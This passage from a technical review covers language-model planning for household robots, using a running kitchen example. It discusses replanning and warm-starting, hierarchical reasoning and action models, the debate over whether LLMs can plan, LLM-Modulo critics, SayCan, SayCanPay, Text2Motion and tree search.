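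Without warm-starting, the model has to plan the rest of the task from scratch each time it replans. A good first plan helps little, because the robot carries out only its first few steps. The task succeeds only if every later plan also begins well, and the chance of that shrinks with each new plan. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 78% of the box tasks with warm-starting when it replanned every two actions, and 18% without it. In the fruit-sorting environment, Llama 4 Maverick completed 59% of tasks with warm-starting and 0% without it.

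Giving the model a record of failed actions also helps directly. If a placement failed because of a collision, the model is then less likely to suggest the same position again. LLM3 uses the same kind of feedback before the robot moves.

The drawback of warm-starting is that the model tends to keep its old plan, including the mistakes. In 21 of the 24 comparisons, warm-starting made the model less likely to break an ordering rule that the previous plan had obeyed. But in 16 of them it also made the model less likely to fix a violation in the previous plan, and six of those differences were significant.

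GPT-4.1-mini's results at sorting fruit illustrate the problem. Only 10% of its first plans followed the order rules, so there was usually something to repair. When it replanned every two actions, it made 16% of the possible repairs without warm-starting but only 2% with it. Its task completion was 33% without warm-starting and 18% with it. The difference in task completion was not statistically significant, but it fits the explanation. Warm-starting is most useful when the first plan is mostly right. A separate program that identifies the broken rule might keep the benefit of warm-starting while prompting the model to change the plan, though Wang and colleagues did not test one.

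The choice of model mattered more than the control horizon. With replanning every two actions, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 74% of the fruit-salad tasks, GPT-4.1-mini 14% and Llama 4 Maverick none. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The reasons for the results should stay relevant longer, because any planner that replans only after a failed action will miss errors that don't make an action fail.

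### A reasoning model above an action model

The simulator gave the planners the exact location of each object and reported whether each action had worked. A robot in a real kitchen has to get this information from its cameras. Many recent systems use two neural networks. A reasoning model takes in the request and the camera feed and outputs one step at a time, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns each step into movement.

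*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical report on an earlier version of its robotics models, calls the upper part the orchestrator. The orchestrator breaks a task into steps simple enough for the VLA and judges when each has succeeded, so that the robot can move on. Hi Robot, another 2025 system, has a similar hierarchy. Wang and colleagues list it among the planners that replan when an action fails or needs intervention, rather than after a fixed number of actions.

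According to Google DeepMind (2025), the lower model in Gemini Robotics 1.5, the VLA, can also split a longer task into shorter segments. "Put the salmon in the microwave" might therefore be one step for the upper model and several for the lower one.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2 (short for "embodied reasoning") as the upper layer. The model is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash and accepts text, images, video and audio, but it produces only text, so it cannot move an arm by itself (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* model card, 2026). Developers give it a list of tools, such as a VLA or a navigation program, and it calls them as needed (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). In the kitchen, it might call the VLA with "open the fridge", watch the video until the door is open, and then call it again with "open the microwave".

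Hansen and Xu also describe a streaming version that can work out the next step while the robot carries out the current one. This would reduce one drawback of a short control horizon, the pause while the robot waits for a new plan.

The published figures for ER 2 mostly concern progress tracking. Google's developer guide *Video understanding* shows two ways to request it. In progress classification, the model classifies the task in a video as 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100% complete at the last frame. In moment finding, it outputs the time the task was completed, or a blank value if it was not.

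Hansen and Xu report 57.4% accuracy at progress classification, which they say is better than competing models. Guessing would give 20% if the five brackets were equally common. The accuracy figure doesn't separate minor errors from serious ones. Being off by one bracket halfway through washing a mug probably does no harm, but mistaking an unfinished step for a finished one could spoil the rest of the plan.

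For moment finding, they report 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is good enough for a robot to notice that the fridge door is open, but in their own example of knowing when to stop pouring coffee, an error of nearly a second could overflow the cup.

There is less evidence about planning itself. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 was better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, at coordinating tools in three arrangements: with a VLA controlling a real robot, with a VLA in simulation, and with a person operating the robot remotely. The last arrangement is useful because a skilled operator removes many movement errors, so the remaining failures are more likely to come from the planner. But a developer can't infer from an improvement over an older model how often a complete household task would succeed.

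Other abilities have appeared mainly as demonstrations. In one, ER 2 directed Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch popcorn. In another, a humanoid and a two-armed robot worked together. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, writes that the system can now carry out tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, and correct itself when a step fails. She gives no success rate for such tasks. In the model card, Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

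Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November 2026 and belongs to the lower layer. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduces it as a VLA with better dexterity, reliability and safety. Google DeepMind's overview of the product family, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, still lists a separate reasoning model for complex multi-step planning. A better VLA can make the same plan more likely to succeed because fewer of its steps fail.

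### Going back to an earlier step

When a step fails, the upper model has to choose which step to return to. If the robot misses the mug, it can try again. If it drops the mug on the way to the sink, repeating "put the mug in the sink" is useless because the gripper is empty.

Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CycleVLA*, built a system that makes this decision near the end of every step, where they say failures often occur. They trained a VLA to output two extra numbers with each movement, one estimating how much of the step is complete and the other signalling when to stop. The system then works as follows:

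1. When estimated progress reaches 90%, GPT-5.2 receives two camera views, the current step and the list of all steps.
2. It decides whether to continue or go back. If it goes back, it chooses the earliest step that would restore whatever is missing, such as grasping an object that has fallen.
3. The arm reverses its recorded movements to where that step began.
4. The VLA generates eight candidate movements, and the robot carries out the one closest on average to all of them.

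Step 4 chooses a consensus rather than the most probable movement. If xᵢ is one of the eight candidates and d measures the distance between two movements, the program chooses:

```
the xᵢ with the smallest value of (d(xᵢ, x₁) + d(xᵢ, x₂) + … + d(xᵢ, x₈)) / 8
```

The idea is that successful movements tend to resemble one another, because the VLA learned from successful demonstrations, so an outlier is more likely to be a mistake.

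On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, these corrections raised the success rate of one VLA from 89.3% to 95.3%, and from 84.4% to 93.6% on the longest tasks. Another version chose consensus movements at the start and at every transition, without asking GPT-5.2 whether to go back. It did slightly better, at 96.9%, but took about 2.2 times as much computation. In simulation, choosing better movements helped at least as much as deciding when to revise the sequence.

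GPT-5.2 also raised false alarms. When Ma and colleagues ended every attempt in which the model predicted a failure, the success rate fell to 79.7%, about ten percentage points below the rate without correction. Roughly one attempt in ten would therefore have succeeded despite the warning. A false alarm does little harm if the robot can safely repeat a step, but more if repeating it disturbs something already in place.

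On a real arm, CycleVLA succeeded in 91% of trials, compared with 80% for the same VLA without correction. There were only 45 trials of each, so the difference is five successes and could easily be chance. Tests with deliberate interference give stronger evidence that the system can recover. Just before the system checked a step, a person moved the target or swapped it for something similar, such as an eggplant in place of a grape. CycleVLA recovered in about 80% of these trials, though checking so soon after the interference may have helped.

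Reversing the arm's motion does not put the objects back, so the VLA has to observe the scene again and start from their new positions. This works for a grape that has rolled across the table. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the robot's actions are reversible. The kitchen robot can retrace its path after failing to grasp the mug, but this does not help if the mug has broken.

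## Whether a language model can plan without a separate search

Most of the planners described so far rely on the language model to find a workable order of steps. A conventional planner searches for one by trying sequences of actions, computing the state each leads to and dropping those that fail. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models cannot plan by themselves. Newer models have since shown that they can, but parts of the paper's argument still hold.

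### The sceptical argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Planning can require search, and the amount of search can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.
2. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes.
3. A model that writes a plan straight down therefore cannot be searching for it, at least not in general.
4. When such a plan turns out to be correct, the model has probably recalled something similar from its training text.

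If the kitchen robot could choose among six skills at every step, there would be more than two billion possible sequences of twelve steps. Good search programs skip almost all of them, but no known method can do that for every problem. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) note that standard symbolic planning is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. "Complete" means that deciding whether a plan exists is as hard as any problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all such problems quickly.

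A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so the amount of computation depends on the length of the text rather than the difficulty of the question. Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether a statement follows from a set of logical facts. Working that out can take unlimited time, yet the model produces its "yes" or "no" as quickly as for an easy question of the same length.

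They also distinguish knowing about actions from assembling them into a plan. A model may know that salmon needs heating and that microwaves have doors, and still have the robot pick up the salmon before opening the door. When the researchers relaxed the rules of their test problems so that actions no longer interfered with one another, more of the models' plans could be executed.

The claim about recall doesn't follow from the earlier steps, though, because a model that cannot search could still have learned a rule that solves every problem of a certain kind. Only experiments can show whether a model is relying on recall or on such a rule.

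### Block problems with disguised names

*PlanBench* (2022) is a collection of planning tests for language models. Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges towers of blocks. The hand can lift only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The standard set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, and the plans take 2 to 16 steps.

Researchers disguise problems to separate planning from recall. In Mystery Blocksworld, every action and property has a new name that gives no useful hint of its meaning. In the kitchen example, the rule "open(fridge) needs an empty hand and a closed fridge" might become "zorp(k4) needs flim and brel(k4)". The logic stays the same, so a search program does equally well on both versions.

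The early scores were poor. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 and InstructGPT solved none of the five-block problems. In tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 problems with familiar names and one with disguised names. LLaMA 3.1 405B, the best model of that generation, solved 376 with familiar names and five with disguised names.

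This collapse is strong evidence that these models relied on familiar words, but much weaker evidence that they failed for lack of search, because Blocksworld can be solved without search. Putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up always works. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that deciding whether a plan exists is much easier in Blocksworld than in planning generally.

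OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was among the first reasoning models, which write a long intermediate text before they answer. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% when the new names were random strings. It solved only 23.6% of a set of 110 larger plain problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a search program, solved every problem in the 600-problem sets in about 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview averaged 40 seconds on the plain ones.

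### Frontier models on competition problems

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. For each problem, the models received the formal description, had one attempt and could not use tools. A program called VAL checked every plan.

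For comparison, they ran three search programs with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. These are the numbers of problems solved, out of 360:

| Model or search program | Familiar names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
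| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers added in a 2026 revision, solved more problems than any of the search programs. Some of the models' valid plans had hundreds of steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729.

The results varied a lot between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while the best search program solved 31. On problems about coordinating planetary rovers, it solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. Using the best of the three search programs for each domain would have solved 253 problems, more than any model did, although that choice depends on already knowing the results.

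Random names still lowered every model's score, unless it was already zero. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) treats such drops as confirmation that recent progress comes from world knowledge and not from symbolic search. That explanation fits GPT-4.1, which lost all 20 of its solutions, but it fits Gemini 3.1 Pro poorly because that model kept 94% of its score.

A model might recognise a disguised domain and then recall what it knows about it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning text shows that it regularly recognised four of the eight domains from their structure and never recognised the other four. If recall explained its success, it should have done noticeably better in the domains it recognised, but its total fell by seven problems in each group.

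Weaker systems remain more sensitive to names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed more and more of the properties in Blocksworld without changing the problems or their shortest plans. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40% when every property had a new name. The model always attempted a plan, but it wrote more malformed and impossible actions. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a language model planning directly scored 0% on two disguised versions of Blocksworld, while a system that combined a model with symbolic planning reached 74% and 79%.

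### Computation that grows with the problem

Reasoning models undermine the second step of the sceptical argument. Each token still gets a limited amount of computation, but the model can write more tokens for a harder problem and use them as working memory. For example, it can note that the robot's hand is full and read that note before choosing the next action. Kambhampati and colleagues had dismissed such intermediate text, arguing that it changes the original question. Their objection is fair if the question is what a model can do without writing intermediate text, but it matters little to someone who needs a plan.

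Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, measured how the reasoning grows. They gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld problems in which it had to dig target blocks out of towers and stack them. Because most of their problems had at most one target in each tower, a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

```
shortest plan = 2 × (number of blocks on top of the targets)
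                + 2 × (number of targets − 1)
```

In one example, seven blocks cover one target and three cover the other. Removing these ten blocks takes 20 actions and stacking the targets takes two, so the shortest plan has 22 actions. Successful runs used about 47 reasoning tokens per action in the shortest plan, or roughly 1,000 for this example.

Gemini 3 Pro solved problems with more than 100 target blocks, while LAMA had difficulty at around 25. However, the comparison favours the model because LAMA had only 60 seconds per problem, and because the problems split into independent parts, so a short rule can solve them without search. Summaries of the model's reasoning suggest that it followed such a rule, listing the blocks above each target and then removing them in order.

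When Bohnet and colleagues put two targets in each tower, the success rate stayed at about 58%, but the share of problems solved with the shortest possible plan fell from 21% to 10%. Even the 21% is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that successful plans stay at the optimal length.

They also disguised Blocksworld as a graph-rewriting problem that didn't mention blocks or towers. Gemini 3 Pro still solved many large problems, although it started failing earlier on some kinds of problem.

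In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) found a much lower limit on a task that looks easier. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-oss 120B to push one box to the far end of a straight corridor. Each step has only one sensible move, yet performance declined once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues suggest that the models miscounted the corridor's length. That would also explain why a search program helped only modestly, since the model still had to describe the corridor to it.

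When Corrêa and colleagues gave GPT-5 a formal description of each problem instead of a map drawn in characters, it wrote valid plans of several hundred steps, so the 25-move limit is not a general limit on planning. Monti and colleagues also capped the output at 32,768 tokens. For robots, their result mainly suggests that a model can fail because it misreads the room, even when the planning is trivial.

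No token budget is large enough for a search that grows exponentially in the worst case. A search program with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory would also run out of time or memory. The complexity argument applies to both kinds of planner, so it can't be used to show that only one of them plans.

Household tasks are usually far from the worst case. A few rules, such as keeping the hand free before opening a door, explain most of the kitchen plan, and the robot can undo most wrong choices. Valmeekam and colleagues discount successes on household benchmarks because the steps interfere with one another less than in classical planning problems. For someone building a kitchen robot, this is a reason to worry less about the theory. A cramped kitchen might be harder, because it could resemble Sokoban, a PSPACE-complete puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid and one bad push can permanently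 block the way. In the competition test, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

### What remains of the objection

A search program such as Fast Downward returns only valid plans if its description of the world is correct. A language model doesn't guarantee valid plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 competition problems with familiar names, and without VAL a user could not have been certain which of its plans were valid.

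An invalid step matters more when the model cannot recover from it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) compared writing a whole plan with acting one step at a time, and ended the run as soon as a model attempted an impossible action. GPT-4o solved at most 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it wrote whole plans and 40% when it acted step by step. On VestaBench, where models could recover from an impossible action, acting one step at a time had worked better.

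The models in this test could check the current state at any time, but did so before only 7.3% of their actions. They were all older models without built-in reasoning, so newer ones may check more often.

The second difficulty is the computing power that language models need. The search programs in the competition test used one processor core and usually finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Reasoning also takes longer as plans grow. At 47 tokens per step, a twelve-step plan needs a manageable 600 tokens or fewer, but a 1,000-step plan needs 47,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning when the names in a problem were replaced with random ones, and it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

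Language models are also poor at recognising that no plan exists. If the microwave is broken and nothing else in the kitchen can heat food, the robot should report that it can't heat the salmon. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocksworld problems, and it correctly identified 27. When the problems used random names, it identified 16% of the impossible ones and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

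The models tested by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recognised an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 attempts, and gave up on a solvable one once in 1,440 attempts. In the robot experiments by Mendez-Mendez, every problem had a solution, but giving up was a common failure, especially for GPT-5 mini. Corrêa and colleagues counted only valid plans, so their results don't show whether the strongest models are better at judging when a task is impossible.

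### LLM-Modulo: the model proposes and other programs check

Kambhampati and colleagues did not conclude that planners should avoid language models. They proposed a design called LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests plans and separate programs, called critics, check them:

1. The language model writes a candidate plan.
2. Each critic checks one aspect of it, such as preconditions, timing or the use of resources. If necessary, the language model first translates the plan into the format a critic needs.
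3. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
4. The loop ends when every critic responsible for correctness accepts the plan, or when the system runs out of attempts.

A critic can simply reject the plan, list its errors or suggest a repair. Other critics can judge matters of taste, such as whether a person would find the robot's behaviour strange, and language models may fill that role. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models should not check correctness. When GPT-4 criticised its own solutions to graph-colouring puzzles, the results got worse, because it failed to recognise correct answers and moved on to wrong ones. In the step-by-step test by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, adding a second copy of the model as a critic made little difference, with 67% of runs ending in an impossible action without the critic and 66% with it.

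Whether a language model can learn to check plans depends partly on the rules of the domain. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) proved that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn from short plans to verify much longer ones if every effect of an action always changes something. If the robot can open only a closed fridge and close only an open one, counting the openings and closings shows whether the fridge is open. Counting fails if actions can be redundant. Suppose the robot wipes a dirty table twice and then puts a dripping mug on it. Counting two wipes and one spill would suggest that the table is clean, but it is dirty. Sarrof and colleagues proved that for some domains with redundant actions, transformers should not be expected to learn to verify longer plans from short ones.

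With VAL as the critic, GPT-4's success rate in Blocksworld rose to 82% within 15 rounds. A critic can reject invalid plans, but the loop succeeds only if the model eventually writes a valid one. On the disguised version, GPT-4 rarely came close to one, so its success rate reached only about 10%.

The reasoning model o1-preview gained more. On the 110 larger Blocksworld problems, its success rate rose from 23.6% to 98.2% within seven rounds, and the total cost rose from $52 to $139. Extra attempts explain some of the gain. If every problem were equally hard and every attempt independent, seven attempts without feedback would solve about 85% of the problems. But the longer problems were harder, so repetition alone would probably have solved fewer.

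For a robot builder, most of the work lies in supplying what the critics need:

- the preconditions and effects of every skill
- an accurate description of the current state, including whether the salmon is actually in the fridge
- the goal as a list of conditions that a program can check
- a motion planner or simulator that can reject movements the arm cannot make
- something safe for the robot to do if no plan passes

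The guarantee holds only if this information is accurate and complete. If the description of wash(mug) leaves out that the robot needs running water, the critics will approve a plan that fails for lack of water. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a language model could draft the descriptions and an expert could correct them, once for each domain.

Experts seem hard to replace in writing the formal description of a robot task. When Mendez-Mendez had language models write it instead, performance was poor in every case. Some descriptions left out the requirement to avoid collisions, and others gave a starting state in which the goal was already met.

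Once a builder has written an accurate description, a search program can often find the plan itself, and Kambhampati and colleagues accept that this may take orders of magnitude less computing power. The planners that lost to engineered ones in Mendez-Mendez's comparison followed the LLM-Modulo design. That design is more useful when a builder can check a plan but has no program that can search for one. In the kitchen, the builder might check a plan by simulating the physics of the mug on the rack, or by asking the owner whether the robot should wipe the table while people are eating.

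## Planning as choosing the step with the highest value

In LLM-Modulo, critics examine a plan after the language model has written it. A planner can instead score the possible next steps before the robot takes one, and choose the highest-scoring step. The terms for this approach come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work.

### States, rewards and values

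Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. Like the planning problems described so far, it has states and actions. It also has transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action leads to each possible next state, and a reward, which is a number the robot receives after each action. In the kitchen, the reward could be 1 when all four goal conditions become true and 0 otherwise. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the robot reached that state.

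A policy is a rule for choosing actions, written π(a | s) for the probability of taking action a in state s. A value function gives the total future reward to expect under that policy. V(s) is the value of being in a state, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking a particular action there. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *How Can LLM Guide RL?*, define the two in terms of each other:

```
Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + sum over next states s′ of  P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)
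V(s)    = sum over actions a of  π(a | s) × Q(s, a)
```

Together, these lines are a form of the Bellman equation. The value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the average value of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The value of a state is the average value of the actions available there, weighted by how often the policy takes them. For a robot that always takes the best action, V(s) is the largest Q(s, a).

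Suppose the robot is about to put the salmon in the microwave. It succeeds 90% of the time and then has an 80% chance of finishing the task. The other 10% of the time, it drops the fish and has a 30% chance of finishing. The action brings no immediate reward, so its value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, which is also the probability of finishing the task.

Estimating the best achievable Q for every action is hard, but a robot that had these values would not need to search. It could take the action with the highest value at each step, because the values already account for everything that follows.

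A language model can stand in for several parts of this description. The probabilities it gives to possible next steps can serve as a policy. It can also predict the state that an action leads to, and estimate how much progress the robot has made and where an unseen object might be. But text from the web doesn't show how often a particular gripper drops a wet mug, so that information has to come from experience with the robot.

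### SayCan: useful and possible

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built SayCan, the best-known planner of this kind. For every skill on a fixed list, a language model estimates how useful the skill would be as the next step, and a learned value function estimates whether the robot could complete it in the current state. The program multiplies the two:

```
score = P(description of the skill | instruction, steps so far)
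        × P(skill succeeds | current state)
```

The multiplication assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, while a completed one makes progress with the probability supplied by the language model.

To get the usefulness score, the program places each skill's description after the prompt and reads the probability that the language model assigns to those words, so the model doesn't write anything. The value functions come from reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the skill succeeds and 0 if it fails. The expected reward is therefore the skill's probability of success, so it serves as an affordance score.

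With invented numbers, the first round in the kitchen might look like this:

| Skill | Usefulness | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick salmon | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Open fridge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Pick mug | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The language model scores "pick up the salmon" higher than "open the fridge", but the fridge is shut, so the robot opens it. The program adds "open the fridge" to the text and scores the whole list of possible steps again, repeating this until "done" gets the highest score.

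SayCan's value function estimates only whether the next skill will succeed, such as opening the fridge during the task of heating salmon. Only the usefulness score relates to the overall goal, and that score is the probability the language model assigns to the skill's description. The robot chooses the skill with the highest product of the two scores, but that product is not a Q-value for the whole task.

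Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions with a one-armed mobile robot and PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. They ran the tests in an office kitchen and in a mock-up of it, where the robot had learned its skills. Three people judged whether the chosen skills would fulfil each instruction, and whether the robot actually fulfilled it.

| Planner | Correct plans | Tasks carried out |
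|---|---|---|
| SayCan, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| Usefulness score only | 67% | not reported |
| Model writes steps, program matches them to skills | 74% | not reported |

Removing the value functions raised the share of wrong plans from 16% to 33%. The value functions mattered most for 11 instructions that depended on the current situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. SayCan planned seven of these correctly with the value functions and two without them.

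In the real kitchen, execution was weaker than planning. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for using a drawer, the planner produced correct plans for all 21 test requests, but the robot carried out only 33% of them. On the longest tasks, the usual planning error was stopping too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. SayCan also had trouble with requests that ruled something out, such as a snack "that isn't an apple". Having the model write a short explanation before scoring the skills helped with these.

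### Where one-step scoring falls short

SayCan must score every skill on its list before each step. Ahn and colleagues defined 551 skills. Scoring all of them at each step of a ten-step task would take 5,510 evaluations by the language model and another 5,510 by the value functions.

Every new skill also needs a feasibility estimate. The public version of SayCan had no value functions, so it used an object detector instead. A detector can show that a mug is on the table, but not whether the robot can grasp it.

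A failed skill causes another problem because the program still adds it to the text as a completed step. If the fridge door sticks, the value function for picking up the salmon should still give a low score, but the language model is less likely to suggest opening the fridge again.

The system also looks only one step ahead. In the second round in the kitchen, the fridge is open and both "pick salmon" and "open microwave" have a feasibility of 0.9. If their usefulness is 0.5 and 0.3, the products are 0.45 and 0.27, so the robot picks up the salmon and then has no free hand to open the microwave. A better language model might rank these two steps correctly, but other dependencies, such as which grasp will make a later movement possible, rarely appear in text.

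### SayCanPay: adding the expected payoff

*SayCanPay* (Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt, 2023) accounts for later steps by multiplying three scores for each action. "Say" is the language model's probability for the action, "Can" estimates its feasibility, and "Pay" estimates how close it brings the robot to the goal. The language model proposes about six actions at a time, so the program doesn't have to score every possible action.

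The researchers trained the Pay model on successful plans from a conventional planner. The last action in a plan has a payoff of 1, and each earlier action's payoff is that of the next action multiplied by a discount δ. Shorter routes to the goal therefore score higher. Actions from unrelated plans have a payoff of 0.

Picking up the salmon too early adds two steps, because the kitchen robot has to put the fish down and pick it up again. With δ = 0.6, the value of picking it up first is 0.6² = 0.36 times that of opening the microwave. On that scale, the scores become 0.45 × 0.36 = 0.16 for the salmon and 0.27 for the microwave, so the robot correctly opens the microwave first. With δ = 0.9, the salmon would still score higher, at 0.36 to 0.27. Adding an estimate of the future helps only if it is strong enough to outweigh the language model's preference.

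SayCanPay can also use beam search to keep several partial plans instead of one. Hazra and colleagues tested it on two tabletop tasks, a grid world and VirtualHome, with two language models. These are averages over the eight combinations. "Shortest" means that the plan succeeded and was as long as the reference plan:

| Score | Success, one plan | Success, beam search | Shortest, one plan | Shortest, beam search |
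|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say | 40% | 49% | 28% | 31% |
| Say × Can | 53% | 61% | 40% | 44% |
| Say × Can × Pay | 58% | 63% | 44% | 49% |

Feasibility made the largest difference. Pay raised the success rate by five percentage points without beam search and by about one with it, though it also made plans somewhat shorter. The second row is a version of SayCan that plans everything in advance, so its result is not a measurement of the original robot system.

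Pay may have added little because the Can model already contained some of the same information. Hazra and colleagues trained Can to pick the planner's actual next action from a few alternatives. Some of those alternatives were probably feasible but badly timed, so Can could learn which action a good planner would take and not just which ones were feasible.

The trained scores could also lower the success rate in unfamiliar situations. When the task of putting blocks in bowls involved new colours or more blocks, one language model succeeded 94% of the time by itself, 26% with Can and 18% with both Can and Pay. The planner needed 400 to 800 example plans for each environment.

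### Text2Motion: whether the whole sequence fits together

*Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) examines physical dependencies between steps. Suppose a robot has a 95% chance of grasping a mug by the handle, but that grip leaves only a 30% chance of washing it properly. Grasping the rim succeeds 85% of the time and leaves a 90% chance of washing it properly. Scoring one step at a time favors the handle, although the chance of completing both steps is 29% with the handle and 77% with the rim.

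Text2Motion makes this comparison for whole sequences. Every skill has a value function, a model that predicts the next state, and adjustable parameters such as the grasp position. A separate program searches for the parameters that maximise the product of the success probabilities:

```
P(all steps succeed) ≈ Q(s₁, a₁) × Q(s₂, a₂) × … × Q(s_H, a_H)
```

Here H is the number of steps, and each a is the set of parameters for one skill. All states after s₁ are predictions, because the planning happens before the robot moves. The full method works as follows:

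1. A language model turns the instruction into conditions that the final state must meet.
2. It writes several complete sequences of skills, and the program finds the best parameters for each.
3. If no sequence reaches the goal, the model proposes a few next skills. The program adds the one with the highest product of usefulness and feasibility to the plan, then returns to step 2.
4. The robot starts once a predicted state meets the goal conditions.

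Value functions can give high scores to situations unlike any in their training, such as putting down a dish that the robot isn't holding. Text2Motion therefore uses several value functions for each skill and rejects the skill if their estimates differ too much.

Lin and colleagues tested Text2Motion on six tasks with boxes, a rack and a hook for pulling distant objects closer, each in ten arrangements. It succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 13% for earlier methods. On the two tasks whose instructions nearly spelled out the steps, the team's versions of SayCan and Inner Monologue completed 50–80% of the subgoals but completed the whole task at most 20% of the time. Both could make progress before an earlier choice blocked them.

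These tasks favour a planner that looks ahead, because Lin and colleagues chose many of them for their physical dependencies. Text2Motion also received the objects' positions from a separate perception system. The results show that whether a step is feasible now can be a poor guide to whether the whole plan is feasible, but they don't show how often this matters in an ordinary kitchen.

### Tree search with the model as predictor

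A planner can also try out different futures in simulation before it chooses a step. In a search tree, each point is a state and each branch is an action. Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, explores the tree in repeated rounds:

1. Starting from the current state, follow the most promising branches to the edge of the tree.
2. Add some possible actions and the states they would lead to.
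3. Continue from one of the new states to the end of a possible plan.
4. Use the rewards along the way to update Q for every action on the path.

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, used one language model both to judge actions and to predict their results. They call the method RAP. In step 1, it chooses the action with the highest value of:

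```
Q(s, a) + w × √( ln(visits to s) / visits to the state after a )
```

The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried, and w sets its weight. Suppose the search has visited the current kitchen state 20 times. It tried opening the fridge 16 times, with an average value of 0.6, and picking up the mug four times, with an average of 0.5. With w = 0.5, the totals are 0.82 for the fridge and 0.93 for the mug, so the next round tries the mug.

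Hao and colleagues tested RAP on Blocksworld problems, grouped by the number of steps in the shortest plan:

| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one written plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, any of ten written plans | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4, one written plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |

RAP solved 64% of the problems overall. The program helped by offering only moves that the rules allowed, so the language model didn't have to track preconditions, which many written plans violate. The program also gave higher rewards to states that met more of the goal conditions. Extra attempts don't explain the gain over written plans, since writing ten did little better than writing one.

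With a larger model, Llama 2 70B, RAP solved 51% of the full problem set when the examples in the prompt weren't matched to the length of the problem, but only 9% of the problems that needed 12 steps. Reasoning models such as o1-preview later solved nearly all of the standard set without a separate search program.

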